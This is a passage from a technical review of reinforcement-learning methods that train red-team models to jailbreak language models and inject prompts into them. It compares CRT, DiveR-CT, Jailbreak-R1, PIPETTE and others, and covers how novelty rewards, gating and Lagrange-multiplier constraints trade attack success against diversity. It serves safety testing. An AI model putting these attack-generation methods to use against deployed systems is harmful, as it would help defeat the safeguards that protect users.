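
They first tried KL weights above and below 0.001, but none matched CRT on both success and diversity. They then raised the sampling temperature for plain reinforcement learning, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Its prompts became more varied, but even at a temperature of 2.0 they were far less varied than CRT's at 0.7. Changing either setting moved the older method along the frontier described in the first section, while the novelty rewards reached a point beyond it.

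Hong and colleagues also tested the added terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and diversity of meaning but did not affect diversity of wording, which fits the calculation above. The Self-BLEU reward raised diversity of both wording and meaning, although it measures only wording. Diversity was highest with the entropy bonus and both novelty rewards together, at about the same success rate.

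In a further test, they varied one weight at a time. A weight of 1.0 was best for each novelty reward, probably because these rewards have about the same range as the judge's score. The weight on the entropy bonus made little difference until it reached 1.0, when success dropped considerably. At that weight, the ten-token prompt from the earlier example would earn a bonus of about 23, while the judge's score cannot exceed 1, so the model gets more reward by writing unlikely text than by attacking the target.

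CRT's developers chose these weights on the same text-continuation task they used for their first comparison, which may make CRT look better on that task. They kept the weights for every other target, so the instruction-following results are a fairer test. They warn that testers must tune the novelty weights to stop novelty from dominating the objective, and that the right values may depend on the model and the task. They suggest adjusting the weights automatically, or using an algorithm that optimizes for novelty only after securing the main reward. Zhao and colleagues later reran CRT with other weights on success, and a later section compares those results with the results of Zhao and colleagues' own method.

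These experiments are dated. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and the instruction-following targets in the main comparison had little or no safety training. The red-team model wrote at most 20 tokens at a time, too few for the elaborate scenarios that current attacks often use. The results show that a novelty reward can improve the trade-off between attack success and diversity, but they are poor evidence of how large the gain would be on a recent model or which weights would produce it.

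### A test on newer models

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a study from NVIDIA, tried a similar sum on larger models. The red-team model was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with safety training. Each input contained an adversarial goal, such as generating malware, a specific example of that goal, and a way to disguise the request. A larger model wrote the examples and disguises, so much of the variety came from the 36,220 training inputs rather than the reward.

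The basic reward was −0.2 for output without a readable attack, 0.0 for a failed attack and 1.0 for a successful one. A language model judged success by answering yes-or-no questions about the response. Training also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the same value as in CRT, but no entropy bonus.

Without a diversity reward, the best model reached an ASR of 85% on the goals it had trained on, compared with 33.89% for untrained Qwen3-8B. On unseen goals, where separate detection software judged success, it reached 29.35%, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. Successful attacks from the best trained models were slightly less diverse on average than those from the untrained model, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. This suggests that the varied inputs prevented the severe loss of diversity seen with plain reinforcement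 learning in CRT's experiments.

The researchers then added a diversity reward, weighted equally with the success reward. Before training, they used the untrained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for the training inputs as a fixed reference set. During training, a new attack earned more diversity reward when its average cosine similarity to this set was lower.

CRT's novelty rewards compare a prompt with what the red-team model has already written during training, so repeating a prompt reduces its reward. The new term instead compares prompts with a reference set that never changes. If the red-team model wrote the same attack 1,000 times and it was unlike anything in the set, every copy would earn the full diversity reward. The term therefore rewards the red-team model for differing from the untrained model, while the KL penalty in the same objective penalizes it for doing so.

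In the pair of runs mentioned in the first section, adding the term helped on new goals. Qwen3-8B was the red-team model, target and judge, and training took one pass through the data. Successful attacks also became more diverse than those of the untrained model, so the term increased variety here despite the fixed reference set. But when the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features.

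In another run, training collapsed and the ASR on familiar goals became extremely low. The run used Gemma-3-12b-it as both target and judge and lasted three passes, the settings that had worked best without the diversity reward. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse but thought further tuning might prevent it.

The weight given to success relative to diversity may have contributed. The main text gives the reward for a successful attack as 1.0, but the appendix on the diversity experiments gives it as 0.2. If the lower figure is correct, success counted for little compared with diversity. Suppose a successful attack has an average similarity of 0.55 to the reference set, and a failed one has 0.30. Subtracting similarity from a success reward of 0.2 gives the successful attack a total of −0.35, below the failed attack's −0.30, so training favours the failure. With a success reward of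 1.0, the successful attack's total rises to 0.45, and training favours it instead. The low reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the appendix also gives 0.2 for the run that went well.

The researchers ran each setting only once because of limited computing power. The two experiments also differed in target, judge and length of training, so they cannot show which difference caused the collapse. They do support Hong and colleagues' warning that weights that work in one setting may fail in another.

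### Rewarding diversity only when an attack succeeds

Under a weighted sum, a failed but original prompt can outscore a successful one because it still earns the diversity reward. Several later methods prevent this by gating the diversity reward, which means giving it only when the attack succeeds.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a red-team model based on Qwen2.5-7B in three stages. First, the model learned from 2,000 examples of attacks. It then practised writing varied prompts that kept to the requested goal, without any reward for success. In the last stage, the reward was:

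- 1.0 plus a diversity reward if the attack succeeded;
- 0 if it failed.

The diversity reward depends on rank. The algorithm samples a group of prompts for the same goal and ranks them by how much each differs from the others in wording and meaning. The least varied prompt receives a reward near 0 and the most varied one near 1. Suppose the three prompts from the earlier example form a group and have ranks of 0, 0.5 and 1. The familiar prompt receives a total reward of 1.0, the novel one receives 1.5 and the original but unsuccessful prompt receives nothing. A failed prompt can never receive a higher reward than a successful one, however novel it is. Among successful prompts, the judge's exact score no longer affects the reward, so the model loses no reward by choosing the prompt that scores 0.70 over the one that scores 0.95.

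The gate also changes what happens when every prompt in a group succeeds. In Tava's experiments, which rewarded only success, such a group contributed nothing to training. With the gated sum, all the prompts earn the same 1.0 for success, and differences in diversity still drive the update. But ranks don't reflect the size of those differences, so even in a group of near-copies, one prompt ranks first and earns the full diversity reward.

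Guo and colleagues attacked eight targets with requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviours. Against GPT-4o, their model had an ASR of 62.0% and a diversity score of 0.987, compared with 49.0% and 0.901 for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest earlier method on both measures. Their model had the highest diversity score against all eight targets and the highest ASR against seven. Against Vicuna-7B, a version that had skipped the first stage had a slightly higher ASR.

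That version used the same rewards in the later stages but reached only 53.5% attack success and 0.863 diversity against GPT-4o, which shows how much the starting examples mattered. Guo and colleagues report that, overall, the training stages moved their models towards higher success and lower diversity. The diversity reward may have slowed the decline, but it did not stop it. The main ablations remove training stages rather than the diversity reward, so they do not show how much the reward contributed.

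Jailbreak-R1's high success rates did not hold in every setting. Kwon and colleagues measured a far lower ASR for it in the tests described in the previous section.

*MJ* (2026), a method for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, includes an optional bonus with a similar gate. It applies only to attacks whose reward is high enough, and a weight sets how much it counts. The bonus for one prompt depends on how much that prompt adds to the variety of its group:

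d = ln[ det(L + I) / det(L₋ + I) ]

L is the table of similarities between all the prompts in the group, L₋ is the same table without the prompt being scored, and I is a table of matching size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, is larger when the prompts are less alike. If embeddings have length 1, a prompt unrelated to the rest of its group gets a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69. In a group of eight identical prompts, each gets ln(9/8), or about 0.12. Unlike a rank, this bonus is small for every prompt in a group if they are all nearly the same.

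### Keeping one reward from drowning out another

Rewards with equal weights can still affect training unequally. Many recent methods, including Jailbreak-R1 and NVIDIA's method, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group of prompts from each prompt's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A reward therefore affects training only to the extent that it varies within the group.

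Suppose half the prompts in a group succeed, so the success reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the diversity reward has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two rewards are unrelated and have equal weights, a typical difference in success affects the total reward ten times as much as a typical difference in diversity. A tester who sets both weights to 1 might therefore wrongly believe the two goals are balanced.

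*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by normalising each reward separately before adding them, so that the weights apply to rewards of equal spread. In the example, success and diversity would then have the same influence. As with ranks, however, trivial differences can become large ones. If the prompts in a group are almost equally diverse, their diversity rewards are divided by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies the differences between them.

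They tested the change while training a red-team model and its target in alternation. With a plain weighted sum, the trained target gave harmful responses to 30.4% of the attacks in one benchmark, compared with 21.8% with separate normalisation. The standard deviations across three seeds were 14.9 and 5.4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The rewards in this experiment covered the success and quality of the attacks and the safety and helpfulness of the target, but not diversity, so the result is only indirect evidence about diversity rewards.

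Bullwinkel and colleagues' red-team model collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. They tried an entropy bonus that adjusted its own weight during training, which increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the model's choice of words random without changing its dominant strategy. They concluded that the reward probably needs to measure strategies instead of words.

*PIPETTE* compares two earlier methods for attacking AI agents that had such word-level measures available. RL-Hammer can use rewards for differences in wording or embedding distance, and *PISmith* uses an entropy bonus. Both kept returning to similar strategies. During training against one small model, *PISmith* succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%. But the agent remained more vulnerable after training on *PISmith*'s successful attacks than after training on RL-Hammer's. The strongest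 of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time after the *PISmith* training and 27.5% after the RL-Hammer training.

*PIPETTE* replaces these measures with a reward for covering new strategies. It breaks successful attacks into a dictionary of reusable components, each meant to capture one way of overriding the user's instructions. A successful attack earns extra reward when the components found so far cannot account for it, so rewording an old strategy should earn little of it. On one benchmark, attacks that adapted to agents trained with the full method succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time. The method also changed how the agents learned from the attacks, so these figures reflect both the new reward and the new defence training.

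## How does a constraint on attack success replace the weight?

A tester who uses a weighted sum decides how much success is worth relative to novelty, and learns only after training what success rate that produces. With DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues' method, the tester instead decides how unsafe the target's responses should be on average, and training adjusts the weight on success until the red-team model reaches that level. Exceeding the level has no value in itself, so training can trade surplus success for more variety.

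To a tester, a prompt whose response scores 0.96 is hardly more useful than one whose response scores 0.83. Since the judge makes mistakes, people might even consider the lower-scoring response the worse failure. Testers also want to know about milder failures, and maximising the score does not encourage a model to find them.

Researchers normally add constraints to reinforcement learning to restrict a system, for instance to keep a robot away from people. In DiveR-CT the constraint loosens the task, because the attacker only has to elicit responses that are unsafe enough, rather than as unsafe as possible.

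### The objective

DiveR-CT keeps the same kinds of terms as CRT but divides them into rewards and constraints. The rewards remain a weighted sum with fixed weights:

N(x) = B_SelfBLEU(x) + B_kNN(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · ln π(x|z)

B_SelfBLEU is the reward for new wording, and B_kNN is a revised reward for new meaning. Zhao and colleagues list a weight of 0.001 for both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. They call their weights CRT's defaults, but Hong and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01.

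The judge's score and the fluency term become constraints:

average R(y) ≥ d

average F(x) ≤ 0.1

The tester chooses the threshold d, and F(x) is the probability that a prompt is not clean text. A classifier estimates this probability by sorting text into four categories: random characters, strings of unrelated words, mildly garbled sentences and clean text.

The paper uses signs inconsistently. It negates scores to turn them into costs, so a threshold of 0.7 appears as −0.7, but one formula subtracts the cost terms and another adds them. The paper also defines the fluency cost as minus the probability of clean text, with a threshold of 0.1. Every prompt would meet that requirement, because a negative number is always below 0.1. The list of settings refers to "not clean" text instead, which gives the workable version above. If all scores and thresholds are positive, a multiplier should rise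 whenever the model fails to meet the corresponding requirement.

The paper's general objective requires every prompt and response to satisfy the constraints, but the algorithm enforces them only on average. Zhao and colleagues consider this acceptable because red teaming, unlike many real-world uses of constrained learning, has no strict requirement on each output. With a threshold of 0.7, some attacks can fail completely as long as others score well above it.

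### How a multiplier finds the weight

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a constraint that rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while the model meets it. DiveR-CT has one for each constraint, λ_R for the unsafe score and λ_F for fluency. Writing N̄, R̄ and F̄ for the averages, the problem becomes:

max over π, min over λ_R ≥ 0 and λ_F ≥ 0, of: N̄ + λ_R · (R̄ − d) + λ_F · (0.1 − F̄)

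This is equivalent to the constrained problem, as minimizing the total over the multipliers for a fixed red-team model shows. If the average score is below d, the first bracket is negative, and raising λ_R lowers the total without limit. If the average score is above d, the total is smallest when λ_R is 0, so the surplus adds nothing. The same holds for fluency. The minimum is therefore minus infinity for a model that violates either constraint and N̄ for a model that meets both. The model with the highest minimum is the most novel one that meets both constraints.

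Training cannot solve the inner problem separately for every possible model, so it alternates between small changes to the model and small changes to the multipliers. The three invented prompts from the previous section illustrate this. The weight now applies to the judge's score instead of novelty, and the example leaves out the fluency constraint.

| Prompt | Score | Novelty | Total at λ_R = 0.5 | Total at λ_R = 1.0 | Total at λ_R = 2.5 |
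|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.575 | 1.05 | 2.475 |
| Novel | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Original but unsuccessful | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the multiplier starts at 0.5. Training favours the unsuccessful prompt, so the average score falls to 0.10 and the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 0.67, the novel prompt has the highest total. The average score then rises to 0.70, which meets the threshold, so the multiplier stops changing.

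With a threshold of 0.9, the novel prompt's attack success is too low, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches 2.0. At that value the familiar and novel prompts have equal totals, and a model that writes four familiar prompts for every novel one has an average attack success of 0.90. The tester chose only the threshold, and the multiplier's final value serves as the weight.

### One training step

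In the main experiments, the red-team model and the target started as copies of the same small model, a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and only the red-team copy changed. Each of the 2,000 training steps went roughly as follows:

1. The red-team model wrote 256 prompts, the target answered them, and the classifiers scored the responses and the prompts.
2. Three critics estimated what the model could have expected to earn. One covered the combined rewards in N, one the unsafe score and one the fluency cost.
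3. The algorithm subtracted each estimate from the actual result. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when a choice turned out better than expected.
4. The algorithm combined the three advantages and used the result to update the red-team model.
5. The average scores in the batch determined the new multipliers.

The update in step 4 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the model can move at once. The critics shared most of their network with the red-team model but had separate output layers. With the signs used above, the combined advantage is:

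A = (A_N + λ_R · A_R − λ_F · A_F) / (1 + λ_R + λ_F)

The division keeps the update from growing with the multipliers. Both multipliers start at 1.0, so each term initially has one third of the total weight. If λ_R rises to 8 while λ_F stays at 1, the unsafe score has 80% of the total weight and novelty only 10%. Raising λ_R therefore reduces novelty's share, even though the novelty weights never change.

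Keeping the advantages separate until this point also makes the multipliers easier to interpret. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses the alternative in GRPO, which has no critics. If an algorithm adds the rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes that standard deviation, which alters the size and direction of the whole update. In the previous section's example, where success varied ten times as much as diversity, doubling the multiplier on success from 1 to 2 would leave the influence of success almost unchanged and halve that of diversity.

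The multiplier for the unsafe score changes according to:

λ_R ← min( λ_R · exp(0.2 · λ_R · (d − R̄)), 10 )

The learning rate is 0.2 and the cap is 10. In the text of the paper, the cap has the same symbol as the normaliser 1 + λ_R + λ_F, which would rarely restrict anything, so the 10 in the list of settings is presumably the real value. The algorithm also applies a momentum of 0.1, which carries part of the previous change into the next one. Ignoring momentum, a threshold of 0.7 gives these results:

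| Current multiplier | Batch average | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 5.0 | 0.5 | 6.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1004 |

Because the current multiplier also appears inside the exponential, it changes faster when it is larger. If the batch average stayed at 0.5, the multiplier would take 24 updates to rise from 1 to the cap, but about 225 to rise from 0.1 to 1.

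At the start of training, the model almost never succeeds, so the average score is close to 0 and the formula should raise the multiplier to its cap of 10 within about eight updates. In a run that Zhao and colleagues plotted, the multiplier did jump to the cap, and it stayed too high to appear on their chart for roughly the first 200 steps. With λ_R at 10 and λ_F at 1, novelty has a weight of one twelfth. DiveR-CT therefore begins much like plain reinforcement learning and gives novelty more weight once the model has learned to attack. If a model never reached its threshold, the multiplier would stay at the cap and the method would become a weighted sum with a fixed weight of 10 on success.

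Zhao and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 and found little difference. They chose 0.2 because it gave the best balance across their four main diversity measures, which they also used to report results.

### Measuring novelty against the nearest prompts

DiveR-CT also changes the reward for new meaning. Zhao and colleagues argue that CRT's average over all earlier prompts becomes less useful as the collection grows.

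Suppose the collection contains t prompts, and the newest prompt earned a reward of r, which is minus its average similarity to them. If the model now writes a near copy of it, the copy faces the same collection plus one prompt with a similarity of almost 1. The change in reward is approximately:

change = −(1 + r) / (t + 1)

Since r lies between −1 and 1, the change is at most about 2 / (t + 1), which shrinks towards 0 as t grows. A prompt unlike any before it earns a high reward, and later copies of it earn nearly as much.

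For example, suppose an outlier has an average similarity of 0.1 to 100,000 earlier prompts, while most prompts have an average similarity of 0.4. The outlier gets a reward of −0.1, and the others get −0.4. The first copy of the outlier gets only 0.000009 less than the original. The model would have to write about 50,000 copies before the reward fell to −0.4, and until then repeating the outlier would get a higher reward than writing an ordinary new prompt.

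DiveR-CT instead averages over the 16 most similar earlier prompts:

B_kNN(x) = −(average cosine similarity between x and its 16 nearest earlier prompts)

Suppose the outlier has a similarity of 0.3 to each of its 16 nearest neighbours, so it earns −0.3. Once it is in the collection, it replaces one of those neighbours for the next copy, which earns −0.34. After 16 copies, every neighbour is a copy and the reward reaches its minimum of −1. Since each batch contains 256 prompts, a model could reduce an outlier's reward to this minimum in a single training step.

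The reward for new wording already behaved this way, because a single close match lowers it no matter how many other prompts the collection contains.

A reward based on 16 neighbours can't distinguish a prompt the model has written 16 times from one it has written 16,000 times. It discourages prompts that are close to many earlier ones, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly the model has covered a whole subject.

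Zhao and colleagues projected the embeddings of the generated prompts onto two dimensions to see how they spread during training. CRT's prompts drifted mainly in one direction, while DiveR-CT's covered the space more evenly. The argument predicts this pattern, but the projection discards most of the information in an embedding, and the two methods also differed in how they treated success.

### Testing the parts separately

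A better test changes only one part of DiveR-CT. Zhao and colleagues did this with the threshold at 0.7. One version treated fluency as a reward to maximise instead of a constraint, and two others changed the number of neighbours. Higher diversity scores are better in every column.

| Version | ASR | Wording diversity | Vendi score, wording | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
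| Full method, 16 neighbours | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Fluency as a reward | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.961 | 0.385 | 0.120 |
| 1 neighbour | 0.682 | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| All earlier prompts | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |

The full method scored higher on all four diversity measures than the version that maximised fluency. The researchers conclude that a constraint gives the model slightly more freedom, because the model doesn't have to make its prompts more fluent than the constraint requires. But the differences are small. On wording diversity, the full method scored 0.834 and the other version 0.811, with standard errors of 0.024 and 0.014 across three runs.

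The results for the number of neighbours are no clearer. Using 16 neighbours gave higher Vendi scores than using 1, but slightly less varied wording. Zhao and colleagues recommend 16 as the best overall choice, which is reasonable, but three runs are too few to show that it is better than 1.

These results also weaken the argument about outliers. If repeating an outlier had been a serious problem in these runs, the version that compared each prompt with all earlier ones should have lost much of its diversity of meaning, but it lost very little. The reward for new wording may have prevented exact repetition, or half a million prompts may have been too few for the problem to develop.

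### Controlling the attack success rate

The four versions differed in their rewards, yet their ASRs all lay between 0.681 and 0.692. The threshold largely determined the success rate, and it continued to do so when Zhao and colleagues changed it:

| Threshold on average unsafe score | ASR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.003 |

A tester can therefore specify a success rate and get approximately that rate, at least with this judge and target. The next section compares the constraint with a fixed weight, including on harder targets.

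All three rates are slightly below their thresholds. The ASR counts every prompt from training, including those the model wrote before it learned to attack. If the first 2% to 4% of prompts had all failed and the rest had succeeded at exactly the threshold rate, the overall rates would be close to these.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised wording diversity from 0.746 to 0.834. Lowering it further to 0.5 raised diversity only to 0.843, even though attack success fell slightly more than in the first step.

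The threshold and the ASR match closely even though they measure different things. The constraint applies to the average score, while the ASR is the share of scores above 0.5. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the two would be equal. If successful attacks averaged 0.97 and failures 0.03, an average of 0.7 would correspond to an ASR of about 71%. The results suggest that the judge in these experiments mostly gave scores near 0 or 1.

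A judge that often gave middling scores would weaken the link. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the model meets it exactly:

- If every response scores 0.7, the ASR is 100%.
- If 40% of responses score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5, the ASR is 40%.

With a threshold of 0.5, the ASR could be almost anything. A tester whose judge grades harm in fine steps could constrain the ASR itself by replacing each score with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. But a near miss would then count the same as a complete failure, which gives a weak red-team model less to learn from.

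The constraint also doesn't specify which prompts should succeed. Failed prompts still earn novelty rewards, unlike in the gated methods of the previous section. A model could therefore meet a threshold of 0.5 by making half its prompts fairly similar successes and the other half varied failures. The novelty reward discourages this by penalising repetition among the successes, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

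### Oscillation

The average unsafe score oscillated around the threshold, and the multiplier followed with a short delay. Such oscillations are common in constrained reinforcement learning. The multiplier keeps rising while the average is below the threshold, so it is near its highest when the average reaches the threshold. The score then overshoots, and the multiplier falls only gradually. By the time it is low again, the novelty rewards have pulled the score back below the threshold.

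Zhao and colleagues found larger multipliers at the 0.9 threshold than at the lower two, as expected if a higher success rate is harder to reach. The fluency multiplier rose and fell by smaller amounts, from which they infer that changes to the model had less effect on fluency.

The method can still control the average success rate despite the waves. Ignoring momentum and the cap, the multiplier can return to an earlier value only if its rises and falls cancel out. Under the update formula, they cancel when the average score over the cycle is approximately equal to the threshold. Individual batches can miss the threshold by a wide margin while the run as a whole meets it.

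Zhao and colleagues believe that the waves help in red teaming, though in most safety applications they would be a defect because the system would repeatedly break its constraint. They think each drop in success frees the model from its current attacks. When the multiplier rises again, the novelty rewards steer the model towards subjects it hasn't used before.

This is a conjecture, because they didn't compare runs with and without waves at the same success rate. The diversity they observed could have come from the constraint and the novelty rewards alone. The waves also create a risk for a tester who wants to reuse the final model, since training may stop while attacks are failing.

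An existing method for reducing the waves could provide the missing comparison. *TCRL* (2026), a study of constrained reinforcement learning outside language models, treats oscillation and overshoot as known problems of ordinary Lagrangian methods. Its PID controller adjusts the multiplier based on the current violation, the total violation so far and how fast the violation is changing. The last term lets the multiplier start falling before the system reaches the threshold. If adding such a controller made DiveR-CT's prompts less diverse at the same ASR, that would support the conjecture.

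### Later constrained methods

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, built a common codebase for comparing five reinforcement learning methods for red teaming, including CRT and DiveR-CT. They report that constrained methods perform better, but their default version of DiveR-CT has a different objective from the original. It maximises the toxicity score and novelty together, in a weighted sum, and constrains only fluency:

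maximise average toxicity + novelty, subject to average F(x) ≤ 0.1

This objective removes the change that DiveR-CT was designed to make. The codebase lets a user constrain toxicity as well, but the published comparison doesn't test whether doing so improves the balance between success and diversity. Zheng and colleagues found that DiveR-CT balanced toxicity and fluency better than CRT did. Their versions of the two methods also used different novelty rewards, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

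Their experience with multipliers was less smooth than that of Zhao and colleagues. They used a plain update:

λ_F ← λ_F + η · (F̄ − 0.1)

With an unsuitable learning rate η, the multiplier oscillated severely and training became unstable. The two reports don't necessarily conflict. Zhao and colleagues tried only three learning rates and used a different update rule with a normalised advantage, and either may explain why their method seemed less sensitive. The severe oscillation also involved fluency, and when fluency drops, the collection fills with gibberish. Even if brief drops in success help a model explore, drops in fluency may not.

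Zheng and colleagues proposed a steadier update, which treats the multiplier as a prediction of whether the model is violating the constraint. It minimises:

−(1 − v) · ln(1 − λ_F) − v · ln λ_F

The value v is 1 if the average fluency cost is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. When v is 1, the minimum lies towards λ_F = 1, so the multiplier rises, and when v is 0 it falls. The size of the violation does not affect the update. The formula also requires a multiplier between 0 and 1, so fluency can never count for more than toxicity. In the experiments, the multiplier moved more smoothly, and the model produced less gibberish while keeping high toxicity scores.

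They then replaced DiveR-CT's reward for new meaning with one based on the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour. The logarithm falls steeply as the distance approaches 0, so this reward penalises near copies heavily. The new version clearly beat CRT and DiveR-CT on text continuation and about matched them on instruction following. The combined score used to compare the methods includes the same distance measure, which favours a method trained on it. All the experiments used GPT-2 as the red-team model and a version of GPT-2 as the target, so they provide little evidence about attacks on current models.

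Some red-teaming research outside language models also uses constraints. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) trains vehicles to create difficult traffic situations. It forbids them to break traffic rules or deliberately cause collisions, and limits another kind of interference with a Lagrange multiplier. Like DiveR-CT, it uses separate advantages for the reward and the cost. But its constraints restrict how the attackers may behave, much like a fluency constraint, whereas DiveR-CT's main constraint specifies how much attack success is enough.

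A tester can also introduce a threshold without a multiplier. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, trained a red-team model in two stages. The first rewarded only novelty and variety. The second continued from that model with a reward for toxicity and a reward for novelty, combined with fixed weights. The toxicity reward for a prompt was:

1 / (1 + exp(−a · (T − τ)))

T is the highest toxicity score among several responses to the prompt, τ is a threshold that rises during training, and a sets how sharp the threshold is. With a at 10 and τ at 0.5, raising a prompt's score from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.10. The formula rests on the same premise as DiveR-CT, that extra toxicity matters less once an attack has succeeded. But it applies the threshold to each prompt separately, and nothing adjusts the weights if the average success rate is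 too low.

In their main comparison, Lee and Lee attacked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Their method had an average toxicity of 0.651 and a Self-BLEU of 0.030 (lower Self-BLEU means more varied). The best of the four earlier methods they tested, CALM, had 0.610 and 0.232. They didn't test DiveR-CT, so the result doesn't show whether two stages work better than a constraint. They describe DiveR-CT as gradually relaxing its safety constraint during training, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the threshold stayed fixed throughout each run and only the multipliers changed.

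## When does a threshold give a different result from a weight?

CRT fixes the weight on success and DiveR-CT fixes a threshold for it, but their objectives are closely related. If DiveR-CT's multipliers stay constant, training maximises:

N̄ + λ_R · (R̄ − d) + λ_F · (0.1 − F̄)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

N̄ + λ_R · R̄ − λ_F · F̄ + (0.1 · λ_F − λ_R · d)

The last bracket has the same value for every red-team model, so it doesn't affect which model is best. The rest is a weighted sum with a weight of λ_R on success. Two testers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would train towards the same goal if their multipliers were equal and fixed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form for language models with several rewards, in which each multiplier is the weight on a constrained reward.

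A threshold can reproduce any result that a weight gives. Suppose the model that maximises N̄ + λ_R · R̄ has an average unsafe score of 0.8. No model with a score of 0.8 or more can be more novel, because its total would be higher. The same model is therefore also the best under a threshold of 0.8. A weight can't always reproduce the result of a threshold, as a later example shows.

### Finding the weight

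A threshold saves the tester from searching for a weight. Zhao and colleagues had to do that search for CRT when they wanted to compare it with DiveR-CT at three success rates. They kept the novelty weights fixed and changed the weight on the judge's score:

| CRT's weight on success | ASR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.055 |

Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the ASR by about 18 percentage points, and lowering it to 0.3 reduced the ASR by about another 25 points. Extending a straight line through the first two results would give an ASR of about 0.66 at a weight of 0.3. Each trial also requires a full training run.

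The right weight also depends on the other rewards. When Zhao and colleagues replaced CRT's reward for new meaning with DiveR-CT's, which compares a prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, CRT's ASR at a weight of 0.4 fell from 0.692 to 0.481. DiveR-CT's reward probably varies more from prompt to prompt than CRT's original average over all earlier prompts, so novelty has more influence at the same weight. Switching DiveR-CT from 16 neighbours to all earlier prompts hardly changed its ASR, because the multiplier could adjust.

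A harder target has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models with much more safety training than the GPT-2 target. They left CRT's weight at its default of 1.0, and its ASR fell sharply. This is probably because most prompts fail against such a target and get similar, low scores, while the novelty rewards stay as large as before, so CRT can earn a good reward from varied prompts that fail. DiveR-CT had a higher ASR and more diverse successful prompts than CRT against both targets.

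This comparison favours DiveR-CT because Zhao and colleagues tuned its threshold (choosing 0.6 to match the ASR of plain reinforcement learning) but not CRT's weight. A larger weight might have restored CRT's success rate. The experiment shows that a weight chosen for one target can fail on another, but it doesn't show that CRT would perform worse than DiveR-CT on these targets if both were tuned.

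### Changing the weight during training

If a threshold's only benefit were finding the right weight, a tester could run DiveR-CT once, note where the multiplier settled and get the same result from a fixed weight. The CRT variant with 16 neighbours allows a rough test, since it has the same reward for new meaning as DiveR-CT with a threshold of 0.5 and happened to reach almost the same ASR.

| Method | ASR | Wording diversity | Vendi score, wording | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score, meaning |
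|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT with 16 neighbours, weight 0.4 | 0.481 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The differences in wording diversity and mean cosine distance are small compared with the variation between runs. The differences in the two Vendi scores are several times their standard errors, although each method had only three runs. DiveR-CT also constrains fluency where CRT rewards it, but in the earlier ablation this choice barely affected the Vendi scores. Most of the gain in Vendi scores therefore probably comes from the constraint on success. One plausible reason is that the constraint's multiplier starts near its cap and falls once the attacks work.

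Research on video games gives more evidence that a changing weight can beat a fixed one. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that earn a task reward for playing well and a novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Across 61 Atari games, an agent trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards had no better than an even chance of beating one trained on the task reward alone. The novelty reward helped a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where task rewards are rare, but hurt performance in *James Bond*.

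Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), reverses DiveR-CT's arrangement. DiveR-CT maximises novelty once success is high enough, while EIPO allows novelty only if it costs no task reward:

maximise J_task + J_novelty, subject to J_task = the highest achievable J_task

J is an agent's expected total reward. Nobody knows its highest achievable value in advance, so EIPO trains a second agent on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The weight on the task reward is 1 + α, where α is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the main agent earns less task reward than the second agent and falls when it earns more.

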